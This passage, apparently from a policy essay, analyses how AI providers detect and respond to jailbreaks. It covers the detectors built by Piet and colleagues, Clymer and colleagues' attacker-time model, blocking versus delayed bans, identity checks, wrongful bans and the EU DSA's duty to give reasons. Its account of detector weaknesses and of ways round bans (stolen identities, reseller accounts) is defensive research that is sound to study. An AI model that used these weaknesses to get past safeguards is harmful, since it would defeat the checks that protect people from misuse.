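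For attacks like these, Piet and colleagues built a second check. When a model gives a harmful answer, the check replaces the harmful question in the prompt with each of ten others and sends each version to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a universal jailbreak. The check caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the same two methods. On the main data, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that worked and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, so the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

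Neither detector requires a provider to let a jailbreak succeed. The first uses only the prompt, so a blocked attempt is as good an example as a successful one. The second needs a harmful answer, but the provider can have the model write one without sending it to the user. Providers can also buy samples. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when they are cheap enough for an amateur, and retrains its classifiers every 24 hours.

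Withholding feedback might still help by making attackers adapt more slowly. Self-training worked because the jailbreaks of 2023 changed slowly, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Visible blocks could speed up the changes enough to make the detector's own labels wrong. The study can't show how large this effect would be, because it replays old prompts, which can't change in response to blocks.

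Its prompts also included a much higher share of jailbreaks than ordinary traffic does, about one in six. If one in 10,000 ordinary prompts is a jailbreak, a detector that flags one harmless prompt in 1,000 will flag about ten harmless prompts for each jailbreak. A provider that retrained its classifier on those labels would mostly teach it that harmless prompts are attacks.

### When one answer is too many

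*Rapid Response* (2024), a study of defences that learn from a few examples of each new jailbreak, lists the conditions needed for this kind of late correction to work. The provider must spot a new jailbreak before malicious users can exploit it and update its system quickly, and each failure must do little damage on its own.

Clymer and colleagues turn the question of damage into a calculation. They measure safeguards by the time they cost an attacker:

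p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker gets answered, Q is how many they would make per day with no safeguards, and E(r) is the time in days they spend getting round the safeguards. The attacker's chance of success, p_post, is the same as it would be without safeguards, p_pre, but they reach it E(r) days later, and many attackers will give up before then.

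Suppose an attacker's project needs 100 harmful answers and the attacker can get ten a day. Without safeguards, the project takes ten days. If the provider closes the account after every five harmful answers and each replacement takes two days, the project takes about 50 days. With a monthly ban wave, the attacker could finish in ten days and lose one account only after it is no longer needed.

In the same paper, the developer allows itself one month to respond when a new universal jailbreak appears. The researchers simulated such a jailbreak and found that risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a month was quick enough. But they chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the method, and the result depends on the assumption that an amateur needs at least two weeks, and often months, to do large-scale harm. They say a month would be too slow if a user could do such harm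 in a few days, and they leave those threats as an open problem.

Some jailbreaks could now lead to harm before a delayed ban takes effect. OpenAI says Astra built a complete attack that ran commands on the victim's computer when a hardened web browser opened a file. Someone who got this code from the model with a jailbreak could use it the same day, and closing the account a week later would not take it back. Riot, by contrast, can return the ranking points that players lose to a cheater.

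Acting later can still be worthwhile when the harm is slow to carry out. Growing a dangerous pathogen takes weeks or months of laboratory work, and a report to the authorities in the first week could interrupt it. The provider needs to know who the user is to make such a report, and a ban alone would not help much.

### Blocking at once and banning later

A provider can decide about an exchange immediately and about the account later. Under this policy, a classifier blocks a dangerous answer, and the user gets a plain notice that doesn't identify the safeguard responsible. The provider records the flag on the account. Monitoring software or staff then review that account's record and those of similar accounts, and decide whether to warn, restrict, ban or report the user. The provider uses the blocked prompts to retrain the classifier and doesn't announce the update.

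OpenAI already combines most of these parts. For Astra, it lists a model trained to refuse, classifiers that act during the conversation, and offline detection that runs afterwards. In OpenAI's own tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves fewer successful jailbreaks for the classifiers and offline detection to catch. The company also has a round-the-clock team for new attacks.

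Under this policy, jailbreakers still see each block, so a provider has little reason to delay banning people who probe its system thousands of times. Waiting makes more sense with a network of spammers or propagandists, because investigators may learn more by watching and no single message does irreparable harm.

Fast bans can also catch legitimate users, such as a virologist whose normal work sets off the classifier and who would reach the ten-flag limit within days. One solution is to slow an account down before closing it. For example, an account with ten flags in its last 100 requests could send only 50 requests a day until a person reviews it. The virologist could keep working during that time. An attacker would reach the limit almost at once and then need about 13,200 account-days to send the same 660,000 queries, or 132 accounts for 100 days or 1,000 accounts for about two weeks.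 If the reviewer finds an attack on the second day, the accounts close after about 100 queries each.

### Identity checks and borrowed accounts

A ban is more effective when it is harder for the banned user to get a new account. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues therefore checks each user's identity, with a service such as the US government's login.gov. Its hired testers keep their accounts during the main test, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time it would have taken to get a new account to their total. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods, such as buying a stolen identity, that the team can't use. This adjustment is likely to matter most, because criminals will choose the easiest method, legal or not.

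Attackers can also use other people's accounts. OpenAI forbids customers to share an account, partly because accounts with several users are more likely to violate its policies. Some customers share anyway, and others buy access from resellers who run many customers through a few accounts. One jailbreaker's flagged requests can then be hard to spot among hundreds of ordinary ones, and banning the reseller's account cuts off customers who did nothing wrong. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, says that OpenAI responded to such practices by limiting how many paid accounts can use one device.

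Theft causes a different problem, because if someone takes over an account and uses it for jailbreaks, the flags go on the owner's record. According to the 每经网 report *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), OpenAI lists security irregularities among its reasons for closing accounts, so the owner may lose the account even if the provider works out that it was stolen. As in games, a long wait before a ban makes this worse. A sudden change of location, device and subject would give the provider a reason to lock the account and contact the owner instead of banning it.

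Banned groups also move between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The full report describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. An identity check at one company therefore achieves less than it appears to unless the company shares what it knows. OpenAI says it shares information with partners where appropriate, though it would have to be careful with unconfirmed accusations.

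### Users banned by mistake

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal. The table combines its newest figures with those for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces the appeal numbers for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
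| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned fewer accounts in the first half of 2025, 690,000, and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). Bans rose almost eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or reviewed appeals more generously.

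If the 42,000 reversals were justified, at least 0.4% of the bans in that half-year were wrong. Most banned users didn't appeal, and if they were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because an honest customer has more reason to appeal than someone with many throwaway accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how many bans were for jailbreaks. In February 2025, its page gave only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban, but the page now also lists violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

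OpenAI's description of its enforcement gives no totals. Complaints from users suggest that linking accounts can lead to wrongful bans. In early November 2026, many ChatGPT users, including some on the $200-a-month Pro plan, reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. According to 新浪网, the closures seemed to come from automatic batch detection and mostly affected accounts registered in bulk, paid for with shared cards, resold, or used in suspected attempts to copy the model. But many users said they had done nothing wrong and that OpenAI had tied them to an account it had already closed. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes a Pro user who denied ever having had another account and lost the appeal in about an hour.

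EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) calls these reports unverified, and some of the people complaining were presumably guilty. OpenAI's support staff told users to appeal through the official form and did not explain the closures, so outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI linked accounts wrongly. Some errors are inevitable, because a family or a small office may share a card and a computer. Another Chinese claim, also in 新浪网, is that Google closed the accounts of hundreds of paying AI subscribers for using OpenClaw, a third-party tool, saying their malicious use had slowed the service.

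People usually lose more when an AI account is banned than when a game account is. Several of the ChatGPT users said they could no longer reach their notes, diaries or work documents. Anthropic lets users on its free and individual paid plans log in after a usage policy ban to export their data, which removes much of the harm of a mistaken ban without giving attackers useful information.

As in games, a delay gives the provider time to catch its mistakes. But a wrongly flagged user keeps adding work to the account, and may not remember the conversation that caused the ban by the time it comes. A warning soon after the first few flags would let an honest user explain. It would also alert dishonest users, though they would already know they had been detected if the provider had blocked their requests.

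### The duty to give reasons

In the European Union, some online services must tell users why they were banned. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If a hosting service removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends or closes their account, because the content was illegal or against its terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, whether automated tools played a part, and how to contest the decision.

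The service must provide this statement by the day the restriction begins, so Article 17 does not rule out delayed bans. A company that marks an account on the 1st and closes it on the 15th must give its reasons by the 15th. Hidden restrictions are much harder to reconcile with the law, because the statement is due by the day the service gets worse. The DSA's preamble mentions "shadow banning", in which a platform makes a user's posts harder to find without telling them.

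A service doesn't have to explain a restriction if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content was deceptive commercial material sent in bulk, which covers much spam. Article 17 also doesn't cover restrictions that carry out an official order to remove illegal content. It has no exception for keeping a detection method secret, but the explanation only has to be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, and a company can describe what a user did without explaining how its classifier detected it.

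It is less clear whether the duty covers cheaters and jailbreakers. A game that stores players' messages or home-made maps is hosting them, so a ban for abusive messages fits Article 17 easily. A ban for running an aimbot is harder to fit, because it punishes the player for using a program, not for anything they asked the company to store. A court might read the article more broadly to include such bans.

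It is also unclear how far the DSA applies to chatbots. The figures in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) cover only the parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic says fall within the DSA, and the overview doesn't name those parts. Conversations that users publish for others to read are the most likely to count as hosting. It is less clear that private exchanges with the model do. Anthropic also says that the EU's reporting forms don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

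In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X, formerly Twitter, had broken Article 17 of the DSA by not properly telling a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, why it had made his account harder to find. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had gone further in 2021, before the DSA existed, in two cases about Facebook's rules on hate speech. It ruled that, with narrow exceptions, Facebook had to tell users in advance that it planned to suspend their accounts, give the reason and let them respond. If courts applied that rule to AI providers, users in a ban wave would get notice before their accounts closed, which would remove much of the surprise.

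Neither case involved a chatbot or a cheat, but an AI provider could choose to follow Article 17 for every ban by telling the user the date and subject of the flagged conversations, the rule they broke and whether a person had reviewed them. A jailbreaker would learn little from this if the provider had blocked the requests at the time, and the OpenAI customer who asked which request had caused a "cyber abuse" warning would have an answer.
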